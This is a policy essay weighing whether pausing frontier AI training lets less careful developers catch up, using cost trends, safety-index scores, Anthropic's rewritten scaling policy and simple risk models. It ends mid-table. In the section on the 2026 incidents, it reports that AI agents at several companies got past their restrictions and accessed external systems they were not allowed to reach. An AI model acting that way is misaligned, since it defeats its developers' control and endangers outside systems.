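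Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. More developers can afford a model of a given quality (the access effect), and every developer gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). In normal times the biggest spenders stay ahead, because they put the savings into a model that nobody else can afford yet.

During a pause, the leaders cannot use the performance effect, while the access effect continues for everyone below them. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar pattern when a task has a natural ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves them and smaller developers catch up. Leaders who lose their technical lead may still keep customers because of their size or because other people's products depend on theirs.

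These costs also help to explain when the lag is fixed in calendar time. Pilz and colleagues cite findings that chips for AI doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better methods halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together the two trends cut costs about 3.6-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget can match a given model once its cost has fallen tenfold:

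| What the slowdown affects | Yearly fall in training cost | Years until a tenth of the budget is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6-fold | 1.8 |
| Methods improve at half speed | 2.2-fold | 2.8 |
| Methods stop improving | 1.4-fold | 6.6 |

If chips and methods both improved half as fast, the lag would double to 3.6 years. If only methods improved more slowly, it would grow by less. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, predicts that a pause would slow progress in methods only slightly and would not affect hardware progress. If so, the lag of smaller developers would barely grow, and Clancy's fixed lag would be nearly right for them. The trends come from image recognition and older chips, though, so the exact figures may not hold for today's language models.

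### Overhang

If chips and methods keep improving while nobody trains larger models, an overhang builds up. A developer whose computing power doubles every six months has four times as much after a year's pause. It could then go straight to a model it would otherwise have reached in several steps. *Pause For Thought* gives this as one reason a short, simple pause could backfire. With a sudden jump, researchers lose the chance to find faults in weaker models first.

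Developers could avoid the jump, at least in theory. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a developer that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research or customers. But a developer that fears its rivals would be tempted to use all of its computing power as soon as the pause ends. A long pause might also shrink the overhang, since investors would have less reason to pay for new data centres.

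Overhang can weaken a lead even when nobody's models have changed. In a paper on agreements, Gan considers a follower that is six months behind and secretly breaks a joint pause. If it starts on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it starts later, it has more computing power and needs less time: 8.6 months after a one-year wait and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who take ten months to discover the breach would therefore find it before the follower caught up if it began on the first day, but not if it began a year into the pause.

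Inspections therefore have to detect cheating faster the longer a joint pause lasts, which costs more. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the two countries would no longer find the necessary monitoring worth the cost. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose these numbers for illustration, so they don't predict how long a real treaty would last. The general mechanism is more believable because it depends only on computing power continuing to grow and cheating remaining possible.

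### Work that moves elsewhere

The calculations so far assume that researchers and computers stay where they are. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that many would move. *Pause For Thought* quotes her as expecting secret laboratories in pausing countries to rent computing power abroad, and the researchers who care least about safety to take remote jobs with foreign companies. Governments outside the pause would try to attract the investment. Companies that stayed might look for loopholes, such as building models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and using them more efficiently.

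A pause gives followers time to catch up, and researchers who move to them from paused companies would also speed them up. If a follower with 500 researchers hires 100 more from paused companies, and its speed rises in proportion, it closes a six-month gap in five months. Belrose also expected safety research to slow down inside the pausing countries, because officials would have to check whether each project might make AI more capable.

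In response to Grace's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised the related objection that attempts to slow AI are likely to fall hardest on developers who care about safety. Public pressure might lead to limits on computing power for companies that say they are building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). Those companies have teams working on its dangers, while a company that dismisses the idea and says it only makes powerful tools might escape the limits.

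Shah's objection is strongest against voluntary pauses, which bind only the developers who agree to them. A law based on the computing power used in training would apply whatever a company calls its product, although the loopholes Belrose describes would still be a problem. Some of Belrose's predictions are more plausible than others. A researcher can change employer in a week, but a frontier training run needs thousands of advanced chips, and pause supporters in the debate wanted governments to track those chips and restrict their export.

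David Manheim, who argued for regulation in the same debate, cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning as restrictions that had worked. Belrose replied that most such treaties fail and that a successful one would require some degree of global tyranny. Manheim thought that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims, and that none had led to tyranny so far. His examples show that countries can work together to hold back a technology, but none of those technologies promised its users as large an advantage as AI does.

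A leading developer can also lose safety-minded staff if it doesn't pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that several senior people responsible for safety or ethics had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would leave without a pause.

### The company pauses of 2026

In 2026 some leading developers paused parts of their work, either as a precaution or after AI agents had got past their restrictions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* describe what OpenAI stopped in August and September. The table lists these pauses alongside Anthropic's later delay. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data,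 and reinforcement learning is a later stage in which it learns from feedback on its own attempts.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run; many research tasks using its Astra model | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks; longer for the largest run and some Astra work | Help Net Security |
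| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests with AI agents | 11 days | Asianet Newsable |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model | Sales of current models | At least six weeks | UNN, Rojas |

OpenAI slowed down in August without a promise from its rivals to do the same. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed its own safeguards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's decision with faster work at Meta. Axios notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some models or offering them to selected partners first, but that neither was stopping.

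OpenAI's August and September pauses add up to about 25 days. If a rival was three months behind and OpenAI made no progress on those days, OpenAI lost at most a little over a quarter of its lead. The loss was probably smaller, because other work continued. But OpenAI also said that its stricter security standards had caused significant costs and delays, and its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Since the monitoring continues after training resumes, permanent safeguards could reduce OpenAI's lead more than the pauses did.

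Anthropic's delay is longer, and Amodei said the company would extend it if safety and security were not good enough by January. Rojas reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. That slows the company down for as long as they stay there.

However, the delay could regain some of the lead it gives up, because one of its purposes is to let Anthropic guard its model weights better, and a rival that can steal or copy less takes longer to catch up. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which a follower learns from the leader lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to nearly 15. The increase is about twice the six weeks Anthropic is giving up, although weights are only one of the things a rival can learn from.

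Fear of losing a lead has probably kept these measures short. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successor is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei had recommended, and UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

The record is too short to show how the pauses affected anyone's lead. Outsiders can see when a model is released but not how its training is progressing, and a model that a rival releases during a pause was usually in preparation long before the pause began. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* puts the usual gap between frontier releases at four to six weeks, which is longer than either of OpenAI's completed pauses. OpenAI was also changing its security at the time, so any later delay could have several causes. Anthropic's delay was still under way in early December.

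Even a six-week pause is too short to show whether followers depend on the leader. Under the formula behind the first table, a follower that relies on its own research would close 23 percent of a six-month gap in six weeks, and one that gets most of its progress from the leader would close 21 percent. Benchmark scores and release dates are far too rough to detect that difference. After a complete six-month halt, the independent follower would have caught up, while the dependent one would still have almost a third of the gap to close.

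## How the average caution of leading developers changes as others catch up

Losing a lead matters most if the developers who catch up are less careful than those who were ahead. People who worry about this sometimes say that the caution of leading developers will "regress to the mean" as the field grows. They may mean a statistical correction for measurement error, less careful companies joining the leaders, or the leaders themselves becoming less careful. A pause doesn't change the size of the statistical correction, but it can affect who joins the leaders and how they all behave.

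### Regression to the mean

Suppose someone scores many developers for caution, using their published policies, tests and statements, and one comes out far ahead. Part of its score probably reflects real caution. The rest may come from good publicity, or from evidence that happened to suit it. The top scorer is more likely than the others to have had that kind of luck, so the best estimate of its true caution is closer to the average:

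expected true value = mean + reliability × (observed value − mean)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between developers. It runs from 0 for a useless measure to 1 for a perfect one. If a measure has a reliability of 0.5 and a developer scores two standard deviations more cautious than average, the best estimate is that the developer is only one standard deviation more cautious.

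In this example, the observer's estimate has changed, but no developer has become less careful. The observer should make the same correction whether or not anyone pauses. The correction also applies to a developer that looks unusually careless, which is probably more careful than it looks. With a reliability of 0.5, the difference in caution between leaders and followers is half as large as it appears, so a follower taking the lead does less harm than one would expect from the raw scores.

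The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides real scores to try this on. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling future systems. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
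|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | |
| Average of all graded companies | 1.40 | 1.27 | −0.13 |
| Average of the seven graded both times | 1.40 | 1.47 | +0.07 |

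Across the seven companies in both editions, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.94. This agreement rules out errors that change from year to year, but not errors common to both editions. Four reviewers served on both panels, and both panels relied mainly on public documents, so a company that wrote excellent reports but behaved carelessly could score well every time.

The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so reviewers find it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, they could not examine spending on protecting model weights. The index's reliability as a measure of caution is therefore probably well below 0.94, though nobody knows how far below. If it were 0.5, the best estimate would be 1.97 for Anthropic and 0.80 for Mistral, which halves the difference between them.

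The result also depends on which average the observer uses. Someone might treat Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a separate population because they were founded by people who took extinction seriously. Those three average 2.32, and adjusting Anthropic's score towards that figure gives 2.49, a much smaller correction. Evidence about founders is therefore useful even to someone who relies mostly on scores, provided it predicts how companies behave.

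### When less careful developers join

A composition effect is a real change in a group that comes from a change in who belongs to it, even if no member has changed. Suppose three early developers score 8, 7 and 7 out of 10 for caution, an average of 7.3. Three others then reach the frontier with scores of 4, 4 and 3. The average falls to 5.5 and the minimum from 7 to 3, although every developer is as careful as before.

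The average score of all graded companies in the index fell by 0.13 in a year because Alibaba Cloud and Mistral joined with low scores. The seven companies in both editions improved slightly, so the fall in the overall average doesn't mean that those companies became less careful on this measure.

This doesn't show that two careless companies had reached the frontier, because the institute chose companies partly by their position on a public leaderboard and partly to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Comparing the top three, who average 2.32, with all nine, who average 1.27, gives a better idea of what catching up might do. If the other six caught up with the top three, the average score at the frontier would fall by almost half.

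Counting every company equally may exaggerate the influence of small ones. If the three newcomers in the first example account for a tenth of frontier model use, the average weighted by use is 7.0, compared with 5.5 unweighted. The weighted average is a better guide to harms that grow with use, such as fraud. But if a single reckless training run could cause a catastrophe, a developer with few customers may be as dangerous as one with many.

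If any single developer can cause a disaster, the least careful developers matter most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three early developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, three newcomers each have an 8 percent chance, and these risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 minus the product of every developer's chance of avoiding one. This is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent, for the early developers alone, and 1 − 0.98³ × 0.92³, or 26.7 percent, with the newcomers included.

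| Developers at the frontier | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Three early developers at 2% each | 5.9% |
| Six developers at 2% each | 11.4% |
| Three at 2% and three at 8% | 26.7% |
| Three at 1% and three at 8% | 24.4% |
| Three at 2% and three at 4% | 16.7% |

Having more developers raises the risk even if all of them are equally careful, but most of the increase in the third row comes from the newcomers' lower standards. Halving the early developers' risk lowers the total by just over 2 percentage points, while halving the newcomers' risk lowers it by 10. A careful company may therefore reduce the total risk more by helping a careless rival improve its safeguards than by improving its own, which are already good.

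The risks are probably not independent, because companies use similar methods and may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, any flaw that causes a disaster at a careful company also causes one at every less careful company. The total risk then equals the largest individual risk, so it rises from 2 percent to 8 percent when the newcomers join. This fourfold increase is close to the 4.5-fold increase with independent risks.

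However, a pause accounts for only part of this increase, because newcomers would probably reach the same capability eventually even if nobody paused. A pause adds risk by preventing whatever protection the early developers would have built during the lead they gave up. If that protection would have cut each newcomer's risk from 8 to 6 percent, the total would have been 21.8 percent instead of 26.7, so losing it adds about 5 percentage points. If the early developers would have used their lead to build better products instead, the pause adds almost no risk.

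### Whether newcomers have to be less careful

The example assumes that newcomers are four times as dangerous as the companies already at the frontier. They may be less dangerous than that, because companies that arrive later may face stricter laws and a more worried public, and can copy safeguards that others have paid to develop.

Anthropic published the first company framework for managing catastrophic AI risks in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, report that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) says governments have started to require such frameworks, citing laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice. Some companies have also followed Anthropic in using classifiers, programs that check questions and answers for help with biological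 weapons.

Meta may be an example of a follower becoming more careful. It rose from sixth to fourth place in the index after publishing a more detailed framework, and reviewers noted that it had begun to engage with the risks of future systems. Z.ai's score improved by as much as Meta's, although Z.ai has no published framework. The institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation. That makes the rating weaker evidence of Z.ai's own initiative, but it also suggests that laws can make a company more careful when its leaders would do little unprompted.

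Laws have not produced good results everywhere. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which the institute regards as a leader in AI safety regulation. xAI has a framework, but reviewers found no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to release decisions. A law that requires companies to publish a framework can easily leave that problem unsolved.

Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the institute's way of measuring safety penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mistral's customers can add the controls they need, and independent experts can examine the models. These advantages make Mistral's score less informative about what happens when a responsible customer uses its models. But an irresponsible customer can remove the safeguards, so openness is no reason to assume that the risk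 is low.

In the example, a law that halved every developer's risk would leave three at 1 percent and three at 4 percent. The chance of at least one disaster would fall from 26.7 percent to 14.2 percent, still more than twice the original 5.9 percent. To get back to 5.9 percent, all six would have to reach about 1 percent. So if the number of developers doubles, even the early ones have to roughly halve their own risk to keep the total risk the same.

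Newcomers benefit from stricter law only if lawmakers pass it before the newcomers arrive. Anthropic had hoped that dangerous new capabilities would persuade governments to act, but it says that its tests gave ambiguous results, that governments have been slow to act, and that policy has shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. If new capabilities don't lead to regulation by themselves, lawmakers could write rules during a pause without waiting for more capable models, but they may feel less pressure to do so while nothing alarming is happening.

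### Anthropic's change of policy

Early developers can also become more or less cautious. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its 2023 safety framework. The old version set out safeguards for each level of capability, and the company committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. The safeguards were meant to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did.

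Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the careless ones would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. A leading developer's policy now includes what is essentially the argument for keeping safety-focused developers ahead.

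The new version still contains some promises to delay, which apply to "highly capable" models: roughly, those that could replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. For AI research, Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised in version 3.0 |
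|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that its risk is contained | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
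| A close competitor cannot make that argument | No specific promise to delay |

The last row applies when less careful developers catch up. A composition effect can therefore cause drift, because the newcomers lower the average and also release Anthropic from a promise that would have applied if it were far ahead. The other early developers have similar conditions, so one careless company could loosen the promises of several others at once.

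Williams and Freund think the change is smaller than it looks. The first version of Anthropic's policy already had an exception for an extreme emergency, and Anthropic later broadened it to allow weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy started with high standards that Anthropic could lower if others didn't match them, while the new one starts with lower standards that Anthropic raises if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

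Anthropic has not weakened the safeguards already in place, and it promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models. But it no longer commits to security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its model weights. It now recommends that level of security for the industry as a whole. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewritten policy but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

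They also describe a fault in the old policy. If passing a capability threshold could force a company to pause, its staff had a reason to conclude that a model had not passed it. Removing that penalty may therefore make risk assessments more honest. The disadvantage is that a company that reports high risk will probably cause much less alarm than one that stops work.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote that he expected some people to be upset about the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. A critic replying on the forum LessWrong recalled Anthropic employees repeatedly describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who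 follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

Anyone who valued Anthropic's lead because the company was bound to pause at a dangerous point now has to rely on its judgment if that point comes. Whether Anthropic broke a promise matters for trust, but less for this argument.

### Drift at the other early developers

In its July 2026 assessment, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. OpenAI can adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind, in the reviewers' view, has effectively dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the same competitive pressure could have led all four to weaken their pledges without any of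 them copying Anthropic.

Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed earlier bans on military use of their models. People disagree about whether working with the military makes AI more dangerous, so these reversals are weaker evidence about caution. They do show that companies can drop published limits within a few years when their opportunities change.

Yet the scores of all four went up. One reason is that the index combines many indicators, so a company can lose credit for abandoning a pledge but gain more for publishing better reports. The number of indicators also rose from 33 to 37 over the year, and the panel changed, so the small increases may mean little. A more serious problem is that models became much more capable. A safeguard that was adequate for a model in 2025 may not be adequate for its successor, so a company could improve its practices and still fall further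 behind the risk.

Low grades for handling extreme risks support this less hopeful reading. In the index's section on plans for controlling very advanced AI, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and every other company an F. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, told the Future of Life Institute that companies had once promised to release new systems only with suitable safety measures, but now planned to release them even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

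Axios notes that several panel members share strong concerns about advanced AI and that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action. Reviewers with other views might have given higher marks. But a generally strict panel would lower every company's score without necessarily changing their order or the gaps between them. The panel's leanings therefore cast more doubt on the failing grades than on the conclusion that Anthropic is more careful than xAI.

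The scores also suggest, as a rough test, that the early leaders have not become more like the other companies. The top three companies in 2025 averaged 2.17 that year and 2.32 a year later, while the other four that appear in both editions went from 0.82 to 0.83. The gap grew slightly, mainly because xAI's score fell so far. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) had already reported in December that the top performers were widening the gap.

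How caution changes next may depend on whom companies imitate. If each of the six developers discussed earlier, with scores of 8, 7, 7, 4, 4 and 3, moves halfway towards the group's average, the top three scores fall to between 6.25 and 6.75, but the lowest rises from 3 to 4.25. If everyone instead imitates the least careful developer, all six end up at 3. The old "race to the top" strategy relied on less careful companies imitating more careful ones, but promises that depend on competitors' behaviour make it easier for the reverse to happen.

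### Promises, behaviour and the incidents of 2026

Developers do not always become less careful when they weaken their promises. OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened their pledges to pause work, but still paused some of it in the second half of 2026. This is some evidence that written commitments are not a good guide to behaviour.

The companies may have paused because of recent incidents rather than their earlier promises. In 2026, models at several leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accessed external computer systems that they were not supposed to. Some of these incidents happened after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the July scores do not reflect those later incidents.

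These incidents do not prove drift. Caution is a matter of effort, and a more capable model can defeat a safeguard even when the company tries as hard as before. Outsiders also learn about such incidents mostly from companies that look for and report them. A developer with poor monitoring might have had just as many without noticing, so counting known incidents could make the most transparent companies look the most careless.

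They do cast doubt on whether the early developers are safe in absolute terms. Suppose each of the three has a 6 percent chance of causing a disaster instead of 2 percent. Their combined risk is then 16.9 percent, and adding three newcomers at 8 percent each raises it to 35.3 percent. The newcomers roughly double the risk in this case, instead of multiplying it by 4.5. So if the leaders are less safe, the case for protecting their lead is weaker and the case for giving everyone time to improve is stronger.

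Similar failures at several companies also suggest that their risks are linked. If none of them can reliably contain AI agents, a careful company in front helps only if it uses its lead to work out how. Sharing the method would then make every developer safer, including those catching up.

### Whether motives matter

All of this assumes that a company's caution depends largely on the people who run it. Another view is that customers and laws decide how AI companies behave, so it matters much less which company leads. Companies that ignore what customers want usually lose them to competitors, and regulation limits what any company can do. These pressures already influence how commercial models behave, and on this view there is no reason to expect them to stop when AI becomes more general.

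If AI keeps improving in small steps at several companies, there may never be the commonly imagined moment when one team builds the first AI that can do everything people can, and that team's intentions then decide what the AI does. The companies' founders would have to satisfy customers and regulators at every step, so people who want AI to go well should pay more attention to laws and markets than to the character of chief executives.

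Investors add to the pressure, because training a frontier model costs so much that a company depends on large technology firms and other investors who expect a return. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Microsoft nearly hired most of the company's staff, and Altman soon returned. A founder who cares about safety may therefore have to run the company much as anyone else would. Critics of voluntary safety policies argued, before Anthropic rewrote its own, that companies would drop such policies when they became inconvenient, and these critics can now cite four examples.

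This view has its own weak points. Developing AI is so expensive that a few companies may end up with little competition, which would give their leaders more freedom. A government could also take over development. Founders who become extremely rich will have political influence that does not depend on their customers.

Markets also encourage some kinds of safety more than others. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop models from inventing facts or ignoring instructions, because customers notice those faults. A small increase in the chance of a catastrophe is harder for customers to notice, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Unless the law gives it a reason, a company that cares only about profit has little reason to prevent that increase, so a founder's motives could make the most difference here.

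The index offers some evidence that markets and law don't fully explain how cautious a developer is. Anthropic and xAI are both American companies that sell general-purpose models, yet Anthropic scored 2.66 and xAI 0.65. Differences between their customers might explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. xAI's low score despite Musk's long record of warnings about AI suggests that a leader's concern is not enough. Caution seems to depend on whether a company turns its leaders' concerns into staff, tests and rules that can delay a product.

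A pause that helps less careful companies catch up has a real downside if motives and internal rules matter as much as those scores suggest. But if customers and laws mostly determine how careful companies are, the downside is small, and so is the support for the claim that giving safety-focused developers early AI makes the world much safer. Someone who thinks motives hardly matter therefore cannot consistently object to a pause on the ground that less careful companies would catch up.

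### Did safety-minded founders make the field safer?

People in AI safety have the same disagreement about the past. Some think the world is better off because people worried about extinction founded or led several of the main AI companies. Others think they mainly made AI arrive sooner.

Supporters of the early start think that without OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, somebody else would eventually have trained large language models, none of the leading companies would have taken the risk of extinction seriously, and an overhang of better chips would have made progress more sudden. Starting early gave researchers weaker models to study and more years to get used to them. Supporters prefer this to a later start followed by a rapid rise in capabilities.

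Critics answer that a product like ChatGPT might not have appeared when it did without the work Dario Amodei and his colleagues did at OpenAI to make the GPT models larger. ChatGPT set off a race between technology companies that drew enormous investment into chips. So the founders may have helped create the hardware growth that supporters cite as a reason to start early. Critics also ask what difference the founders' stated concerns made at the time.

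One defender of the founders concedes that releasing GPT-3 sped up development without directly benefiting safety. The defence is that it helped indirectly, because companies aware of the risk stayed ahead. Supporters add that one more safety-minded employee at such a company barely affects how soon advanced AI arrives, but may help make it safe. This argument supports joining an existing company more than it supports founding another.

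Anthropic cites the spread of safety frameworks to other companies and into law as evidence of its influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks within months. This is probably the clearest benefit that outsiders can check, though the companies might have written similar frameworks anyway as governments became interested. The provisions on pausing in four of the frameworks are now much weaker, so the lasting benefit may be mainly disclosure and the laws.

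Part of the dispute can be put into numbers. Suppose that without safety-minded founders there would have been three developers, each with an 8 percent chance of causing a disaster, or 22.1 percent in total. If the founders replace all three and bring each risk down to 2 percent, the total falls to 5.9 percent. But their success may also attract new developers who would otherwise have stayed out:

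| Extra developers at 8% that the founders attract | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| One | 13.4% |
| Two | 20.3% |
| Three | 26.7% |

With these figures, the founders make the world safer if they attract up to two extra developers and more dangerous if they attract three. The table leaves out timing, which could change the answer either way. Critics would add the harm from having less time to prepare, while supporters would subtract the benefit of years of experience with weaker models.

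How people weigh those years depends largely on whether they think companies can make advanced AI safe by working on the models they already have. Supporters of the founders tend to think so, so they value an early start and careful people at the frontier. Many critics expect this approach to fail, some because they doubt anyone could keep control of an AI that keeps learning and changing itself. These critics think a careful company gains very little by arriving first, and that the time lost in getting there could have been used to find another approach or reach an agreement not to build such systems.

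## When the time gained by a pause outweighs the advantage lost

A pause gives developers time to make their models safer, but it may also let a less careful developer finish first. A simple model with two developers makes it possible to compare these effects.

### Two developers

Suppose a careful developer and a less careful one are both trying to build AI capable of causing a catastrophe, and only the first to succeed matters. The total risk is then

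*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *o*

where *p* is the chance that the careful developer is first, *c* is the risk that its AI causes a catastrophe, and *o* is the same risk for the other developer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the careful developer has an 80 percent chance of being first, and that the risk is 10 percent from its AI and 30 percent from the other developer's. The total risk is then 14 percent. Suppose also that a year's pause cuts the careful developer's risk by a fifth, to 8 percent, and the other's by a tenth, to 27 percent. If the careful developer is still 80 percent likely to be first, the total falls to 11.8 percent. If the pause lowers that chance to 60 percent, the total rises to 15.6 percent. The table repeats the calculation for developers that differ less, also with invented numbers.

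| Risks before the pause (careful, other) | Total without a pause | Total after a pause, *p* still 80% | Total after a pause, *p* down to 60% | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30% | 14.0% | 11.8% | 15.6% | 68% |
| 15%, 25% | 17.0% | 14.1% | 16.2% | 52% |
| 10%, 12% | 10.4% | 8.6% | 9.1% | 14% |

The lost lead matters only to the extent that the careful developer is safer than the other. With risks of 10 percent for the careful developer and 12 percent for the other, the pause reduces the total risk even if the careful developer's chance of being first falls to 60 percent.

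Writing *p*′, *c*′ and *o*′ for the values after the pause, the pause lowers total risk if

(*p* − *p*′)(*o*′ − *c*′) < *p*(*c* − *c*′) + (1 − *p*)(*o* − *o*′)

The right side is the benefit of the extra time, and the left side is the harm from the lost lead. In the top row, the extra time lowers risk by 2.2 percentage points. Each point of *p* that the careful developer loses adds 0.19 points of risk, because the two risks are 19 points apart after the pause. The developer can lose about 12 points of *p* before the pause does more harm than good. In the bottom row, it can lose almost 66 points.

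The middle row corrects the top row for regression to the mean. If an observer's measure of the developers' risks is half reliable, apparent risks of 10 and 30 percent become best estimates of 15 and 25 percent. This correction alone makes the pause worthwhile at 60 percent.

These results assume that both developers use the time to make progress on safety. If the less careful one makes none, the break-even chance in the top row rises from 68 to 73 percent. If neither makes any, the pause can only do harm.

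A fall to 60 percent may also be optimistic for a developer that stops alone. A company three months ahead of an equally fast rival would be nine months behind after pausing for a year.

### When the AI itself wins the race

Safety-focused developers who race do so because they think somebody else will build the same thing anyway. Grace tests this reasoning with a series of two-player games. In an ordinary arms race, a player loses one unit by building weapons, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. So each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

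Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose everything. A player who builds alone now expects to lose 1 unit, two players who both build expect to lose 6 each, and a player who holds back while the other builds loses 10. Each player does best by copying the other. With her payoffs, building is better regardless of what the other player does if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and holding back is always better if it is above 90 percent.

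The units are arbitrary, and Grace acknowledges that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of research. If extinction were a loss of 100 units instead of 10, both players would be willing to hold back at any risk above about 8 percent. But if one player was already building, the other would still do better to build too, up to a risk of 90 percent, because a second builder adds no danger in this game. The game therefore supports restraint by agreement much more than restraint by one side.

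In the extreme case, nobody can control the AI, so the AI itself may win whichever developer finishes first. Grace argues that there is no reason to race if winning means death for both sides. In the two-developer model, *c* and *o* would then be equally high, so *p* would make no difference.

Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which one side's safety research partly helps the other. In one example, AI built without safety work has a 7 percent chance of destroying humanity. One player can race, with a 50 percent chance of finishing first, or put everything into safety and be certain to lose. The opponent only races, but half of the first player's safety work carries over to it. Grace finds that the first player should choose safety. If risk falls in proportion to safety work, the opponent's AI then carries a 3.5 percent risk instead of 7 percent. She doubts that these models are very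 good, but they show that the answer changes with plausible inputs.

One objection is that survival is not all that matters, because the other side may have worse values or make foolish decisions that nobody can reverse. Suppose success by the less careful developer is worth a fifth less than success by the careful one. With risks of 10 and 12 percent, the year's pause does harm unless the careful developer's chance of being first stays above about 71 percent, compared with 14 percent if both successes were worth the same. Someone who cares mainly about who controls AI therefore has a stronger reason to protect a lead than someone who cares mainly about accidents.

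### People who die while the world waits

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers a drawback of pausing that the two-developer model leaves out. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He takes a "person-affecting" standpoint, counting only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, building superintelligence is like having risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

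His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching at a risk *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

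Waiting is usually better than either choice, at least for a while. Bostrom supposes that the risk falls by a fixed fraction every year as safety research continues, while people keep dying at a constant rate. Launch is best when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The table gives the best delay in years under this formula.

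| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
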